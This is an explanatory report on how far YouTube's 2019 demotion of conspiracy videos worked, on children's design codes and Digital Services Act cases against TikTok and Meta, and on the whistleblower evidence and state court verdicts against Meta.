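In December 2019 YouTube said that its changes had led to an average 70% drop in the time Americans spent watching borderline videos. The figure covers only viewing that came from recommendations, on channels the viewer didn't subscribe to. It compares the average for 28 days in September and October 2019 with the level in January, when YouTube began making the changes. YouTube had made more than 30 separate changes since January, so the figure doesn't measure the effect of any one of them.

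Total viewing of borderline videos must have fallen by less than 70%, unless viewing through other routes fell just as sharply. Suppose Americans watched 100 hours of these videos in January, half through such recommendations and half through subscriptions, searches and links. If the first half fell by 70%, to 15 hours, and the other half stayed the same, the total would be 65 hours, a fall of 35%. The total would be higher if some viewers went looking for the videos that YouTube had stopped suggesting.

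YouTube has not always described its results carefully. In June 2019, YouTube's *Our ongoing work to tackle hate* reported a fall of over 50% in watch time from these recommendations. The version on the company's Indian blog (Google, 2019) gave the same figure as a fall in views. By 2025, a page on YouTube's website described the 70% as a fall in watch time on "non-subscribed, recommended content", leaving out the word "borderline". Read literally, that would mean most of YouTube's recommended viewing had disappeared.

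### Chaslot checks the result

Chaslot's method could also test whether YouTube had kept its word. *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* (Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid, 2020) tracked the recommendations from October 2018 to February 2020, including about three months before the announcement.

Each day the researchers took the latest video from each of more than 1,000 news and information channels and collected the first 20 recommendations beside it. They did not log in, so viewing history did not affect the recommendations. They kept the day's 1,000 most recommended videos and used software to estimate how likely each was to promote a conspiracy theory, based on its title, description, transcript and comments. In a test on 340 videos they had labelled by hand, the software identified 86% of the conspiracy videos, and 78% of the videos it flagged were conspiracy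 videos.

Conspiracy videos made up almost 10% of the recommendations at their peak in late 2018. The share began to fall steadily in April 2019 and briefly reached 3% in early June. A second measure gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, since more people see those. This weighted share rebounded after its low point in May, and by the end of the study it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced its policy.

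The 40% and YouTube's 70% can both be right. YouTube measured watch time across all its American users in the autumn, while Faddoul and colleagues counted suggestions from a selection of channels and continued into the winter. They called YouTube's claims "mostly consistent" with what they saw before the rebound. Their data also suggest that YouTube's starting point, January 2019, came just after a boom in conspiracy videos, so some of the fall might have happened anyway.

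YouTube seems to have acted mainly on whole channels. Ten channels that had supplied more than 20% of the conspiracy recommendations before April 2019 fell to less than 0.5%. Five others, including Fox News and the Science Channel, rose from less than 0.5% to 25%. The researchers thought these larger channels, most of which mix legitimate videos with conspiracies, benefited from a trusted status. Alternatively, the software may have misclassified some of them. Viewers' comments made up more than half the weight in its score, so an ordinary news report could look conspiratorial if it attracted conspiratorial commenters.

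YouTube had almost stopped recommending videos on the subjects it had named in public, as well as videos claiming that vaccines cause autism. The study also found no recommendations for conspiracy videos about the new coronavirus, although such videos were on the site. YouTube still recommended videos about aliens building the pyramids, religious prophecies and QAnon, a conspiracy theory about a secret cabal in the American government. Faddoul and colleagues concluded that deciding what to demote was more a question of policy than of technology.

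Chaslot had an interest in finding both that his campaign had worked and that YouTube still needed watching. The study partly supported both conclusions, so its results don't show that he was neutral. But his co-authors were at the University of California, Berkeley, and they published their list of channels, their training videos and the recommendations they had flagged, so others could check the work.

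### Audits by other researchers

The New York Times' *Can YouTube Quiet Its Conspiracy Theorists?* also reported that YouTube was recommending far fewer conspiracy theories a year after the announcement, and that progress had been uneven. AlgoTransparency says the analysis the newspaper published was its own, so the article is not independent confirmation.

Independent researchers have instead mostly asked whether YouTube leads people from ordinary videos to extreme ones, or keeps them there. An audit by Hussein, Juneja and Mitra (2020), cited in *YouNICon* (2023), a dataset on conspiracy videos, found that recommendations can create filter bubbles on misinformation topics, where someone who watches one such video is then offered more of the same. Faddoul and colleagues saw this too, though the effect weakened during their study.

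Personalisation could strengthen the effect of recommendations, and a test run without logging in would miss this. A 2022 report from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics, listed in the AI Incident Database, was about claims of fraud in the 2020 American election. According to the headline of one news story about the report, YouTube's algorithm had pushed these claims to Trump supporters.

Ballard (2023) wrote in *Perhaps YouTube Fixed Its Algorithm. It Did Not Fix its Extremism Problem* that the research seemed to show YouTube had "substantially addressed" the problem of recommendations leading people towards extremism. But Ballard objected that YouTube still hosted a huge amount of dangerous material, which spread through other apps and through recommendations, especially in languages other than English. Tubefilter had made a similar point about links from other sites in 2022.

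Together, the audits suggest that YouTube became less likely to introduce casual viewers to conspiracy theories, but that the change had less effect on people who already watched them. We would expect this because the policy did not change subscriptions.

### Press, advertisers and YouTube's own staff

AlgoTransparency claims to have "prompted YouTube to change their algorithm", although it shares the credit with journalists, academics and charities. Chaslot's data featured in much of the critical coverage. YouTube's three examples also included flat-earth videos, which were among those he had tracked most publicly. But this is weak evidence of his influence, since a flat earth is the first conspiracy theory many people would think of. EU DisinfoLab's *The many faces fighting disinformation*, a sympathetic profile, describes Chaslot's effect on the platforms as harder to understand than his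 effect on public debate.

Other journalists could claim a more immediate influence. *Up Next* (Kelleher, 2019) points out that YouTube made its announcement a day after BuzzFeed published an investigation of its recommendations. YouTube could not have designed a new policy in a day, but the story may have affected when it announced the change. Faddoul and colleagues also mention pressure from legislators.

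Advertisers gave YouTube a financial reason to act. Many refuse to appear beside borderline videos, so YouTube calls each view of one "a lost opportunity to monetize". It adds that such videos cause distrust among the public, the press and policymakers, and concludes that "Responsibility is good for business." YouTube gave this explanation two years after the change and wanted to look both principled and prudent, but advertisers' reluctance is still a plausible motive.

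YouTube's own staff had suggested much the same policy. One employee wanted to flag videos that fell just short of the hate speech rules and stop recommending them, according to a Bloomberg investigation quoted in Slashdot's *YouTube Executives Ignored Warnings, Letting Toxic Videos Run Rampant*. The response to this and similar proposals was, in effect, "Don't rock the boat." YouTube already knew how to do it, because it had kept racy and violent videos out of its recommendations since 2011. It probably acted in 2019 because doing nothing had become riskier. Chaslot helped to make it riskier, but no published document shows how much his work mattered to the people who made the decision.

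### A cheap change for YouTube

YouTube could demote borderline videos without asking anyone to watch less. In December 2019 it said that they made up a fraction of 1% of what Americans watched, less than meditation videos did. For someone who watches an hour a day, that is under 36 seconds. The share may have been higher before the change, but viewers who aren't shown a flat-earth video are shown something else, often with an advertisement that pays better.

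YouTube may even have gained from the change. When it demoted "salacious or tabloid-type content", watch time rose by 0.5% over two and a half months compared with leaving such videos alone. We can't assume that the same happened with conspiracy videos. YouTube says these are no more engaging than others on average, and its evidence is that flat-earth videos get relatively few views. But low view counts don't prove this, because a recommendation system can offer a video to the few people who will watch for hours. Chaslot told KQED that some viewers feel they are discovering a hidden truth.

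Either way, YouTube stood to lose little, whereas a cut in total viewing would have reduced its advertising revenue from cookery videos as much as from conspiracy videos. The 2019 policy left autoplay and endless suggestions in place. It counts as a substantive change because YouTube altered its ranking and many people saw different recommendations as a result. But it did little to meet Harris's demand that companies stop competing for users' time.

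### What remained by 2026

By March 2021, YouTube had extended the policy to every country where it operates. It also set a goal of keeping borderline videos recommended from channels the viewer doesn't subscribe to below 0.5% of all views. This target was loose, and YouTube may have met it before setting it, because it had already estimated that borderline videos from all sources made up a fraction of 1% of viewing in the United States.

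The goal still appeared in a YouTube guide in late 2025. In March 2026, a YouTube help page still had a section on reducing borderline content and described the human raters, but it gave no target. The page said YouTube sets "a high bar" for what it displays prominently, but did not explicitly say that YouTube demotes borderline videos.

Meanwhile, YouTube had relaxed its rules on what people may post. In June 2025, the New York Times reported that the company had told moderators to leave up some videos in which as much as half the content broke the rules (Fielding, 2025, *YouTube allegedly allows more harmful misinformation amid internal policy shift*). That September, YouTube offered creators it had banned under old rules on COVID-19 and election misinformation a way to return (CBS News, *YouTube to start bringing back accounts of creators banned for misinformation*).

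These decisions concern removal, but they could also weaken the recommendation policy. YouTube defines a borderline video partly by how close it comes to breaking the rules, so when it drops a rule, a video that came close to breaking that rule may no longer count as borderline. YouTube could still demote the video if its raters judge it to be harmful misinformation. Outsiders would need a new study like the one Chaslot co-wrote to find out whether it does.

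Demotion has become a routine tool. YouTube also uses it against people who re-upload other creators' short videos, according to *Re-uploaded Shorts lose reach as YouTube favours original clips* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no start date for the change and no status screen where channel owners could check whether it applied to them.

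## Design rules in Britain, the European Union and American states

YouTube adopted its policy on borderline videos voluntarily, so it can weaken the policy on its own. Legislators have tried to require design changes by law. A design code is a legal standard for how companies must build and set up a product, usually to protect children, as distinct from rules about content. Britain was the first country to adopt one. The European Union has a broader law that covers some of the same features, and several American states have passed laws that technology companies are challenging in court.

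### How Britain got its code

Beeban Kidron, the person most responsible for the British code, was never a technology employee. She is a film director who sits in the House of Lords as an independent and chaired 5Rights, a children's rights charity. In December 2017, with the government's backing, she proposed amending a data protection bill to require the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the data protection regulator, to write standards for "age-appropriate design". The Children's Commissioner for England credited "the campaign led by Baroness Kidron" in *Children's Commissioner Anne Longfield's statement on amendment to the Data Protection Bill*.

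Kidron (2017), in *Data Protection Bill*, thanked children's charities, academics, Prince William's task force on cyberbullying and fellow peers, but did not mention Harris or any other campaigner from inside the companies. She did thank Martha Lane Fox and Joanna Shields, among others, for assuring the House that regulating design was technically possible, which some peers had doubted. Lane Fox sat on Twitter's board, and Shields had run Facebook's business in Europe. People with industry experience therefore helped the code through Parliament, although they didn't lead the campaign for it.

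Kidron also wanted the regulator to examine features whose only purpose is to keep a child online. She listed names for them, including "sticky", "reward loops" and "captology". The founder of the Stanford lab where Harris had studied coined "captology" to mean the study of computers as persuasive technology. Kidron and Harris were drawing on the same body of ideas, but this doesn't show that she got them from him.

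The insiders appear most clearly at the next stage, when the ICO asked for evidence on what the code should contain. Facebook and Snapchat had denied designing for addiction. 5Rights Foundation's submission contrasted these denials with Sean Parker's account of how Facebook's founders had tried to consume as much of people's time and attention as possible. It also cited Harris's work and the Truth About Tech campaign. Schillings, a law firm that published a report on persuasive design with 5Rights in 2018, also quoted Parker and was glad that insiders were "openly discussing their unease".

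The insiders gave British campaigners a way to answer the companies, but the idea of a code did not come from them. Harris gave evidence to the House of Commons Digital, Culture, Media and Sport Committee on 22 May 2018 (*Oral evidence*, 2018), but that inquiry was about fake news, and the data protection bill became law the next day.

### What the code says about defaults and nudges

The code took full effect in September 2021. It covers any online service that people under 18 are likely to use, even if it is meant for adults. Its 15 standards require private settings by default, and companies must switch off location tracking and profiling unless they have a compelling reason to leave them on. Profiling means using a child's data to predict what the child is like or will do, as a personalised feed does.

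A nudge is a design feature that steers people towards the choice the designer prefers, such as a large green "yes" button beside a "no" in small print. ICO's *Nudge techniques* says companies must not use nudges to make children hand over unnecessary data or turn off privacy protections. The regulator's consultation draft, ICO's *Age appropriate design* (2019), also told companies not to nudge children to "extend their use". This was close to what Harris had been asking for, but the final standard leaves that rule out and only suggests that companies consider encouraging children to take breaks.

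Part of the idea remains in another standard, ICO's *Detrimental use of data*, which warns that features that use personal data and make it hard for children to stop are likely to break data protection law. It tells companies to avoid autoplay that relies on a child's data and to provide pause buttons. It bases this on advice from Britain's chief medical officers, who wanted more research and asked companies to be cautious in the meantime.

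Because the code rests on data protection law, whether it covers a feature depends on how the feature works as well as what it does to the child. Suppose one app automatically plays the next episode of a cartoon to every viewer, while another uses a girl's viewing history to pick the clip most likely to keep her watching. The guidance clearly applies to the second app but may not apply to the first, even if she finds both equally hard to leave.

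Ignoring the code is not an offence in itself, but the regulator and the courts must take it into account when they decide whether a company has broken data protection law. Britain strengthened the code's legal basis in February 2026. Companies must now consider children's need for greater protection when they design a service, according to *Comply with the Children's code to protect children's privacy online*. 5Rights Foundation's *New UK data law* says that Kidron also secured this amendment.

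### Counting what companies changed

In *Impact of regulation on children's digital lives* (Wood, 2024), a report from a research centre at the London School of Economics (LSE), Steve Wood identified 128 changes that Meta, Google, TikTok and Snap had announced between 2017 and early 2024 to protect children's privacy and safety. He sorted them into four types. Meta announced 61 of the changes, TikTok 31, Google 25 and Snap 11. The annual number peaked at 42 in 2021, the year the code took full effect.

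| Type of change | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Default or permanent design feature | 63 | Private accounts for younger teenagers |
| Tool that a child or parent must use | 37 | Parental controls |
| Information | 21 | Screen-time reminders |
| Support | 7 | Ways to report other users |

The timing suggests that the law was an important cause. Of the 63 default changes, 12 came before 2021 and 25 came during that year, most of them in the summer and early autumn as the September deadline approached. The type of change is better evidence. Companies had mostly been adding optional tools, and then they began changing defaults, which the code specifically required.

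Other pressures were growing in 2021. In May, for instance, American state attorneys general urged Facebook to drop its plan for a children's version of Instagram. Frances Haugen's disclosures are less likely to explain the changes, many of which came before newspapers began publishing the disclosures in September.

Only five of the companies' announcements mentioned a law, and none mentioned the British code. Wood points out that companies have little incentive to credit regulation, since this might encourage more of it. That is plausible, so we can't tell from the announcements whether regulation influenced the companies' decisions.

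Wood was not a neutral judge. He had been a deputy commissioner at the ICO and had overseen the code's development, 5Rights funds the research centre, and Kidron co-wrote the foreword. He discloses all this and the limits of his data, and the numbers are useful even to someone who doubts his interpretation.

Wood describes a smaller case that is better evidence that the code changed what a company did. 5Rights told the games website Poki that it was breaching the code by, among other things, tracking children by default. After eight months of discussions, Poki switched to high-privacy defaults and stopped tracking precise locations, but only for users in Britain. If Poki had changed its mind about children's privacy, it would probably have made the changes everywhere. The account comes from 5Rights, which had an interest in showing that the code worked.

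### What the count leaves out

A count of announced changes gives each one the same weight, whether a company makes millions of teenagers' accounts private or rewrites a help page. TikTok's 60-minute prompt would also count as one change, though it barely reduced teenagers' use. The total depends partly on how companies write their announcements, and it misses changes they make quietly. When Wood wrote to 50 companies for information, only eight replied. He warns that more announcements don't make a company's product safer.

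Most of the changes also had little to do with attention. Wood classified 56 as responses to harmful content and 41 as responses to broader risks such as loss of privacy. One exception came in August 2021, when Google said that YouTube would turn autoplay off by default for users under 18, a change Harris has asked for. The British code is a more likely cause than Harris, given the date and the code's guidance on autoplay, but Google applied the change well beyond Britain, which the code did not require.

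Wood repeated the study for 2024 to 2026 and recorded 108 changes across 70 services, including games and AI chatbots, according to LSE's *New report signals more work needed in child online safety* (2026). At the four largest companies, optional tools such as parental controls had overtaken defaults as the most common type of change. Wood criticised this shift for moving responsibility from the company to the child.

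Although the shift looks bad, it may partly reflect earlier progress, since a company can make accounts private by default only once. Posos Devrani (2026) suggests this in *Regulation is working. That might be the problem*, though she also thinks that companies are focusing on whatever is easiest to document. Both explanations may be true. In any case, parents rarely use the controls, as Instagram's figures showed, so a growing number of tools is a poor guide to how many children they protect.

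Surveys of children are a more direct measure. Britain's Online Safety Act, a separate law about harmful material, introduced new duties to protect children in July 2025. The communications regulator Ofcom still found that 73% of those aged 11 to 17 remembered seeing harmful content within a four-week period, as reported in PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks*. This figure does not measure whether children find it easier to stop scrolling. No comparable survey seems to exist for the design code.

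### The European Union's duty to manage risk

The EU's Digital Services Act, which took full effect in February 2024, has no rule against infinite scroll. It makes companies responsible for the risks that their designs create. Four of its requirements can reach addictive design:

- The largest platforms, those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, must assess the risks of their design at least once a year (Article 34).
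- They must take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures against those risks, which can mean redesigning the product or its recommendations (Article 35).
- Any platform open to children must give them a high level of privacy, safety and security (Article 28).
- Platforms may not use "dark patterns", which are designs that trick or manipulate people into a choice (Article 25).

The largest platforms must also offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling, which any user can choose.

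This approach lets the law cover features invented after it passed, but it also gives companies more to argue about. A regulator enforcing a ban on autoplay would only have to check whether videos start by themselves. The European Commission, which enforces the act against the largest platforms, has to show that a company misjudged a risk or did too little about it.

Insiders had some opportunity to influence the act. Haugen spoke to the European Parliament in November 2021, five months before negotiators agreed on the text. Her evidence may have strengthened the case for the law, but the Commission had proposed it almost a year before she spoke, and the proposal already contained the idea of assessing risk.

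### TikTok Lite

The Commission achieved its quickest success, within weeks, against TikTok Lite, a version of the app that had recently launched in France and Spain. Its rewards programme let users earn points for activities such as watching videos and exchange the points for gift vouchers. In April 2024 the Commission opened an investigation because it suspected that TikTok had released the programme without properly assessing whether it was addictive. The Commission threatened to suspend the programme during the investigation, but TikTok suspended it first. That August, the Commission accepted TikTok's promise to withdraw the programme from the EU permanently and made the promise legally binding.

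The cause is unusually clear, because TikTok withdrew the rewards within days of a specific legal threat. The change has a good chance of lasting, since TikTok also promised not to launch a replacement that would get round the withdrawal. Wood's account of the case mentions no insiders. But TikTok gave up very little. It had offered the rewards in only two EU countries for a few weeks, and its main app, whose feed keeps people watching without vouchers, did not change.

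### The cases against TikTok and Meta

Acting against TikTok's main app has been harder. The Commission opened a wider investigation of TikTok in February 2024, covering addictive design among other issues, and took two years to reach a preliminary finding on addictive design. Such a finding is the Commission's provisional view that a company has broken the law, and the company may reply before any decision.

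In February 2026 the Commission said that infinite scroll, autoplay and highly personalised recommendations put TikTok in breach. It said the app could put people in "autopilot mode" by constantly rewarding them with new videos. Harris had made much the same argument about infinite scroll to the Senate in 2019. The resemblance shows how widely the idea had spread, but there is no documented link between his testimony and the finding.

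A final decision against TikTok could bring a fine of up to 6% of worldwide turnover. That could be about $11 billion, based on the $186 billion in sales that its parent company, ByteDance, reportedly hoped to reach in 2025. TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and promised to fight them, according to *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk* (Stokel-Walker, 2026).

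The Commission reached a similar view of Instagram and Facebook on 10 July, according to Euronews' *EU demands Facebook and Instagram dismantle 'addictive' design features* (2026). Stanciuc (2026), in *EU: Meta's autoplay and infinite scroll breach the DSA*, put the possible fine at up to $12 billion and wrote that the Commission was ordering Meta to disable autoplay and infinite scroll. At this stage, though, the Commission can say what it thinks Meta should change but can't yet compel Meta to change it.

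More findings against TikTok followed, on the protection of children in July and on "rabbit holes" in November. A rabbit hole forms when someone watches a few videos on a topic such as sadness or body image and the feed shows more and more like them. In *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, Isola (2026) explains that the Commission faulted both TikTok's assessment of this risk and its measures against it. Isola expects the reasoning to matter for other large platforms with similar feeds.

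Dittmer (2026) writes in *Can EU Action Against TikTok Rabbit Holes Lead to Real Social Media Design Change?* that the November findings closely resemble those of two Amnesty International studies, which documented how TikTok's feed could lead children who watched videos about mental health towards depressive and suicidal material. Dittmer works for Amnesty, so has a reason to stress the similarity. Still, outsiders seem to have produced the most relevant public research.

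By November the Commission had issued five preliminary findings against TikTok, but the company had faced no far-reaching consequences, according to Zentrum für Digitalrechte und Demokratie's *EU-Kommission entdeckt bei TikTok das Kaninchenloch* (2026). The German organisation argues that the Commission could already step in. The TikTok Lite case suggests that threatening to do so can work, at least when the company has little to lose. TikTok would lose far more if the Commission suspended infinite scroll, so it would probably go to court.

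Dittmer wants binding rules instead of further small adjustments. The Digital Fairness Act, a consumer protection law on which the Commission consulted the public in 2025, could set direct rules on addictive design and apply them to smaller companies too. A direct rule would be easier to enforce than a duty to manage risk, although companies could look for a new feature with the same effect as the one it restricts.

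### American laws and the right to free speech

Wood notes that California's Age-Appropriate Design Code Act of 2022 drew extensively on the British code, so the insiders' arguments that 5Rights had used may have reached California partly through that code. NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Meta and Google, sued, and a federal judge blocked the law in 2023, before it took effect.

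The dispute concerned the First Amendment, which stops American governments from restricting speech. California's law required companies to assess whether their designs could expose children to harmful material, and to plan how to reduce the risk. In August 2024 an appeals court found this requirement probably unconstitutional because it made companies judge speech for the state. It sent the rest of the law back to the lower court, which blocked the entire law again in March 2025. Britain's code also relies on risk assessments, but British companies cannot challenge it under the First Amendment.

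New York and California passed narrower laws on feeds in 2024. Both define an addictive feed broadly as one that selects posts using data about the user, and they forbid companies to give one to a child without a parent's consent. A child can still search or see posts from accounts they follow, newest first. Both laws also limit notifications at night. New York's restrictions could take effect only after detailed rules from the state's attorney general, who published a draft in September 2025.

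These laws target the features the insiders complained about much more directly than the British code does. They could also have a larger effect, since chronological feeds greatly reduced use in the 2020 election experiment. But the participants in that experiment were adults, and the effect on children would also depend on how many parents consented and how many children claimed to be adults.

Whether such laws survive depends partly on whether choosing posts for a feed counts as speech. In 2024 the US Supreme Court said that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts according to its own standards, much as a newspaper editor does. It did not decide whether the same protection covers a feed that responds only to how users behave.

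The cases in the earlier sections show how hard that line is to draw. Facebook's 2018 formula ignored the tone of comments, which looks more like a reaction to behaviour than an editor's judgment. YouTube's decision to demote flat-earth videos was clearly a judgment about content. Most large feeds both react to behaviour and judge content. The more accurately insiders describe a ranking system as a machine for predicting clicks, the stronger the state's case, so their technical knowledge could be more useful in these lawsuits than their general warnings about addiction.

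In September 2025 a federal appeals court let most of California's restrictions on feeds stand. It reasoned that their constitutionality could depend on the particular algorithm, so NetChoice could not challenge them on behalf of all its members. But the court blocked a requirement to hide like counts from children by default, finding that it singled out one kind of content. Meta has since accepted hidden counts for teenagers in its settlement with the states, so states may be able to obtain design changes through settlements that they can't impose by statute. Federal courts were still ruling on laws about minors' feeds in August 2026, and none of these results is final.

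The insiders' influence on the feed laws is easiest to see in the wording. New York's law is called the Stop Addictive Feeds Exploitation for Kids Act, and California's is called the Protecting Our Kids from Social Media Addiction Act. Harris and his colleagues did much to popularise the idea that feeds are addictive, but so did parents, psychologists and Apple's investors. The shared wording is therefore weaker evidence of influence than the 5Rights submission, which cites Parker and Harris.

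### Keeping children out altogether

Some governments have restricted access to social media instead. In December 2025 Australia began requiring major social media companies to keep people under 16 from holding accounts. The British government commissioned the research firm Savanta to study what parents and children thought of a similar ban. Health Professionals for Safer Screens' *Reclaiming Childhood in the Digital Age* argues that Britain urgently needs both an age limit and safer design.

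A ban could reduce children's use more than any change to a feed, but it leaves the feed unchanged for older users. It also depends on companies knowing who is a child. In a British survey that Posos Devrani cites, almost half of children thought age checks were easy to get round, and about a third said they had done so. A 14-year-old who gets past a ban by posing as an adult will use the adult version of the app, without the private account or muted notifications that a design code might have provided.

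## Meta's whistleblowers and the court cases that followed

American states could act against Meta without new laws on design because their consumer protection laws already forbade companies to mislead the public. In 2021 a former Facebook employee gave the states reason to think that Meta had done so. In March 2026 two juries found the company liable in cases about harm to young users.

### Haugen's documents

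Frances Haugen worked on Facebook's civic integrity team until May 2021. Before leaving, she copied thousands of pages of internal research and discussion. She gave them to the Wall Street Journal, Congress and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices what companies tell investors. The documents included the memos on the 2018 News Feed change and the results of the like-count test, but the ones that mattered most in the later court cases were about teenagers.

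The Journal's series began on 13 September 2021, and its article on Instagram and teenage girls appeared the next day. It quoted a 2019 slide that read, "We make body image issues worse for one in three teen girls." The finding covered only girls who already felt bad about their bodies, about a third of whom said Instagram made them feel worse. Facebook replied that on 11 of the 12 problems in the survey, girls who were struggling were more likely to say Instagram helped than hurt. Both results rest on teenagers' own judgments about what affected them, so neither establishes cause. The slide was still valuable to prosecutors, even if it was wrong, because it recorded what Meta's researchers had told their colleagues.

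The first change to a product came within two weeks. On 27 September, Adam Mosseri paused work on Instagram Kids, a planned version for children under 13. In May, state attorneys general had asked Facebook to drop the plan, but it had carried on. The timing of the pause, so soon after the Journal's article, is good evidence that the disclosure caused it. But Facebook lost no existing revenue, because it had not yet released the app. Mosseri also argued that children under 13 were already using Instagram with false ages, and the pause did nothing about them. Five years later, Arturo Béjar told a jury that Meta's approach to these children was "don't ask, don't tell", as Fortune (2026) reported.

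Haugen revealed her identity on 3 October 2021 and testified to a Senate subcommittee two days later. Mark Zuckerberg answered in a Facebook post that it was "just not true" that the company put profit ahead of safety. The states later used that post as evidence against the company and had Béjar dispute it in front of a jury.

### Béjar's warning

Béjar, the former engineering director who later tested Instagram's safety tools, worked at Facebook from 2009 to 2015, mostly on cyberbullying. He returned as a consultant to Instagram's well-being team from 2019 to 2021, partly because of how people had treated his teenage daughter on Instagram, according to NPR's *Whistleblower Arturo Béjar leads testimony in landmark trial against Meta* (2026). Albuquerque Journal's *Former Meta safety engineer testifies in Santa Fe trial* recounts that when she posted videos of herself with cars at 14, men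 replied with sexual advances and requests for nude photos.

Béjar's main contribution was to promote another way to measure harm. Meta published the share of views that went to posts breaking its rules, which was tiny. His team asked users what had happened to them in the past week, and more than one in eight of those aged 13 to 15 reported an unwanted sexual advance.

Both kinds of figure can be accurate. If five in every 10,000 posts people view contain bullying, a girl who looks at 500 posts a day, or 3,500 a week, will probably see one or two of them each week. Meta could truthfully report a rate of 0.05% while most of her class came across bullying every week. The rate would also exclude any message that upset her without breaking a rule.

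Béjar sent these findings to Zuckerberg and other executives on 5 October 2021, the day Haugen testified. By his account, Zuckerberg never replied. Béjar took his concerns to the Journal and the Senate in November 2023. The states had sued Meta two weeks before he testified, so his testimony can't have prompted their lawsuit.

Béjar was more important as a witness. He testified in New Mexico in February 2026 and for the states in Oakland that August, where NPR called him a linchpin of their case. He told the Oakland jury that Instagram's optional safety tools were "designed to fail", like an air bag the driver has to switch on for every trip. On cross-examination he agreed that his colleagues were well qualified and that nobody had solved the problems he worked on. Meta's lawyer apparently wanted to show that the problems were difficult, which is compatible with Béjar's complaint that the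 company didn't try hard enough.

### What prosecutors found for themselves

In November 2021, a group of state attorneys general announced an investigation of Instagram, citing recent reports about Meta's internal research. They had already raised concerns in their letter about Instagram Kids, but the disclosures gave them specific documents to ask for. In October 2023, 33 states jointly sued Meta in federal court, and nine other attorneys general filed their own cases.

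Haugen could copy only documents her job gave her access to, and only until she left. Prosecutors, by contrast, could demand records by subject, ask for newer ones and question executives under oath. In their complaint, for instance, the states said Meta had received more than 1.1 million reports of Instagram users under 13 since early 2019 and had disabled only a fraction of the accounts. The figures on how few teenagers used Take a Break also emerged through the lawsuits. New Mexico's investigators set up accounts posing as children to see who would contact them. The state's lawyers presented recorded testimony from Zuckerberg and Mosseri as a central part of their case, according to Associated Press' *Trial against Meta in New Mexico highlights video depositions by top executives* (2026).

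George Volichenko, who had worked on Instagram's well-being team, testified because the states subpoenaed him. Two former executives, Béjar and Brian Boland, were witnesses in New Mexico (Hughes, 2026, *Former Meta executives hope New Mexico trial leads to better safeguards*). In Los Angeles, a former vice president told the jury that he had quit over safety and that Meta's experts did not understand its algorithms (Clough, 2026, *Meta Doesn't Understand Its Own Algorithms, Ex-VP Testifies*). Former employees could explain to a jury how the company had made the decisions recorded in its documents.

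Haugen's influence on the private lawsuits is easier to see. Matthew Bergman, a lawyer who had sued asbestos companies, founded the Social Media Victims Law Center after her disclosures. His firm helped represent the plaintiff who won in Los Angeles.

The states might have sued Meta without Haugen, because Kentucky and other states obtained damaging documents from TikTok without a comparable leak. But they began investigating TikTok only after they had started investigating Meta. Haugen probably hastened and strengthened the case against Meta, while prosecutors supplied most of the evidence about what executives knew and decided.

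### Suing over the design

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, protects websites from liability for what their users post. If a 13-year-old develops an eating disorder after watching dieting videos on Instagram until three in the morning, and her parents sue Meta over what the videos said, Section 230 will probably end the case. Their lawyers can instead object that Meta built an endless feed, sent her a notification at midnight and failed to warn her of risks its researchers had described. A state that sues can also argue that Meta told the public its apps were safe when it knew otherwise. Meta made those assurances itself, so they are not user content.

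Insiders are most useful for the claims about warnings and assurances. An executive can be wrong about safety without lying, so the plaintiffs' lawyers need to show what the company knew at the time. An internal slide can do this even if outside scientists would find it unconvincing as research.

The lawyers who brought the Los Angeles case focused on features such as infinite scroll and autoplay to get around Section 230, according to ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026). The companies' lawyers objected repeatedly during the five-week trial when questions came close to content. New Mexico took a similar approach, and the New Mexico Department of Justice (2026) describes its case as being about Meta's "own design choices and deceptive statements, not user content".

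Judges have not agreed on how much this approach allows. In 2024 the federal judge in the states' case found that Section 230 protected Meta from some claims about features, but she let the states pursue claims over Meta's allegedly misleading statements. In August 2026 an appeals court refused to halt the case. Law360's *Meta Loses Appeal Days Before Social Media Trial Begins* reports that the court said Section 230 can be a defence against liability but doesn't make a company immune from being sued. The court decided only that it couldn't hear Meta's appeal yet, so it did not endorse the states' theory.

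### New Mexico

New Mexico sued Meta in December 2023 and was the first state to win. Meta told the jury it had always warned the public that some harmful content gets past its safeguards. "Meta disclosed this, it did not deceive anyone," its lawyer said, according to Bloomberg Government's *Meta Says Child Safety Isn’t Guaranteed in New Mexico AG’s Trial* (2026). On 24 March 2026 the jury found that Meta had willfully engaged in unfair and deceptive practices, and the penalty was $375 million. Much of the case was about adults using the apps to exploit children, so the verdict was only partly about designs that hold attention.

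Judge Bryan Biedscheid then held a second trial, without a jury, to decide whether Meta had created a public nuisance, meaning a harm to the whole community that a court can order someone to fix. On 6 August he compared the psychological harm to children from Meta's apps to pollution from factories. He ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for five years of mental health screening, treatment and education, according to IAPP's *A view from DC*.

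He also ordered changes to Facebook and Instagram in New Mexico. Maruf (2026), in *New Mexico judge orders Meta to pay $567 million*, and ABC News' *New Mexico judge orders new child safeguards for Meta* (2026) describe the main ones:

- a limit of 90 hours of use a month for people under 18
- no push notifications to them during school hours or at night
- private accounts by default and hidden like counts
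- deletion of accounts and data belonging to children under 13
- warnings on the apps, and an end to romantic or sexualised conversations with Meta's chatbots

The limit of 90 hours a month works out to three hours a day. The teenagers in TikTok's experiment averaged about 108 minutes a day on that app, or 54 hours a month. Someone who used Instagram that much would never reach the limit. It is aimed at the heaviest users, who may need it most, and as written it is at least stricter than a reminder they can dismiss.

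The state had also asked for a ban on autoplay, according to KVIA's *$375 Million landmark verdict against Meta; judge rejects request to postpone trial* (2026). Biedscheid did not restrict autoplay, infinite scroll or recommendations. He wrote that changing the algorithm's design would probably violate the First Amendment and Section 230, and that restricting features Meta's competitors also used would harm the company. Campaigners such as Harris make the same point about competition when they call for industry-wide rules, but here it helped Meta keep the features.

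None of these changes is guaranteed. Meta has no deadline for making them and has said it will appeal. Many of them require Meta to know which users are children, but federal privacy law prevents the court from ordering Meta to collect personal data from children under 13 to check their age.

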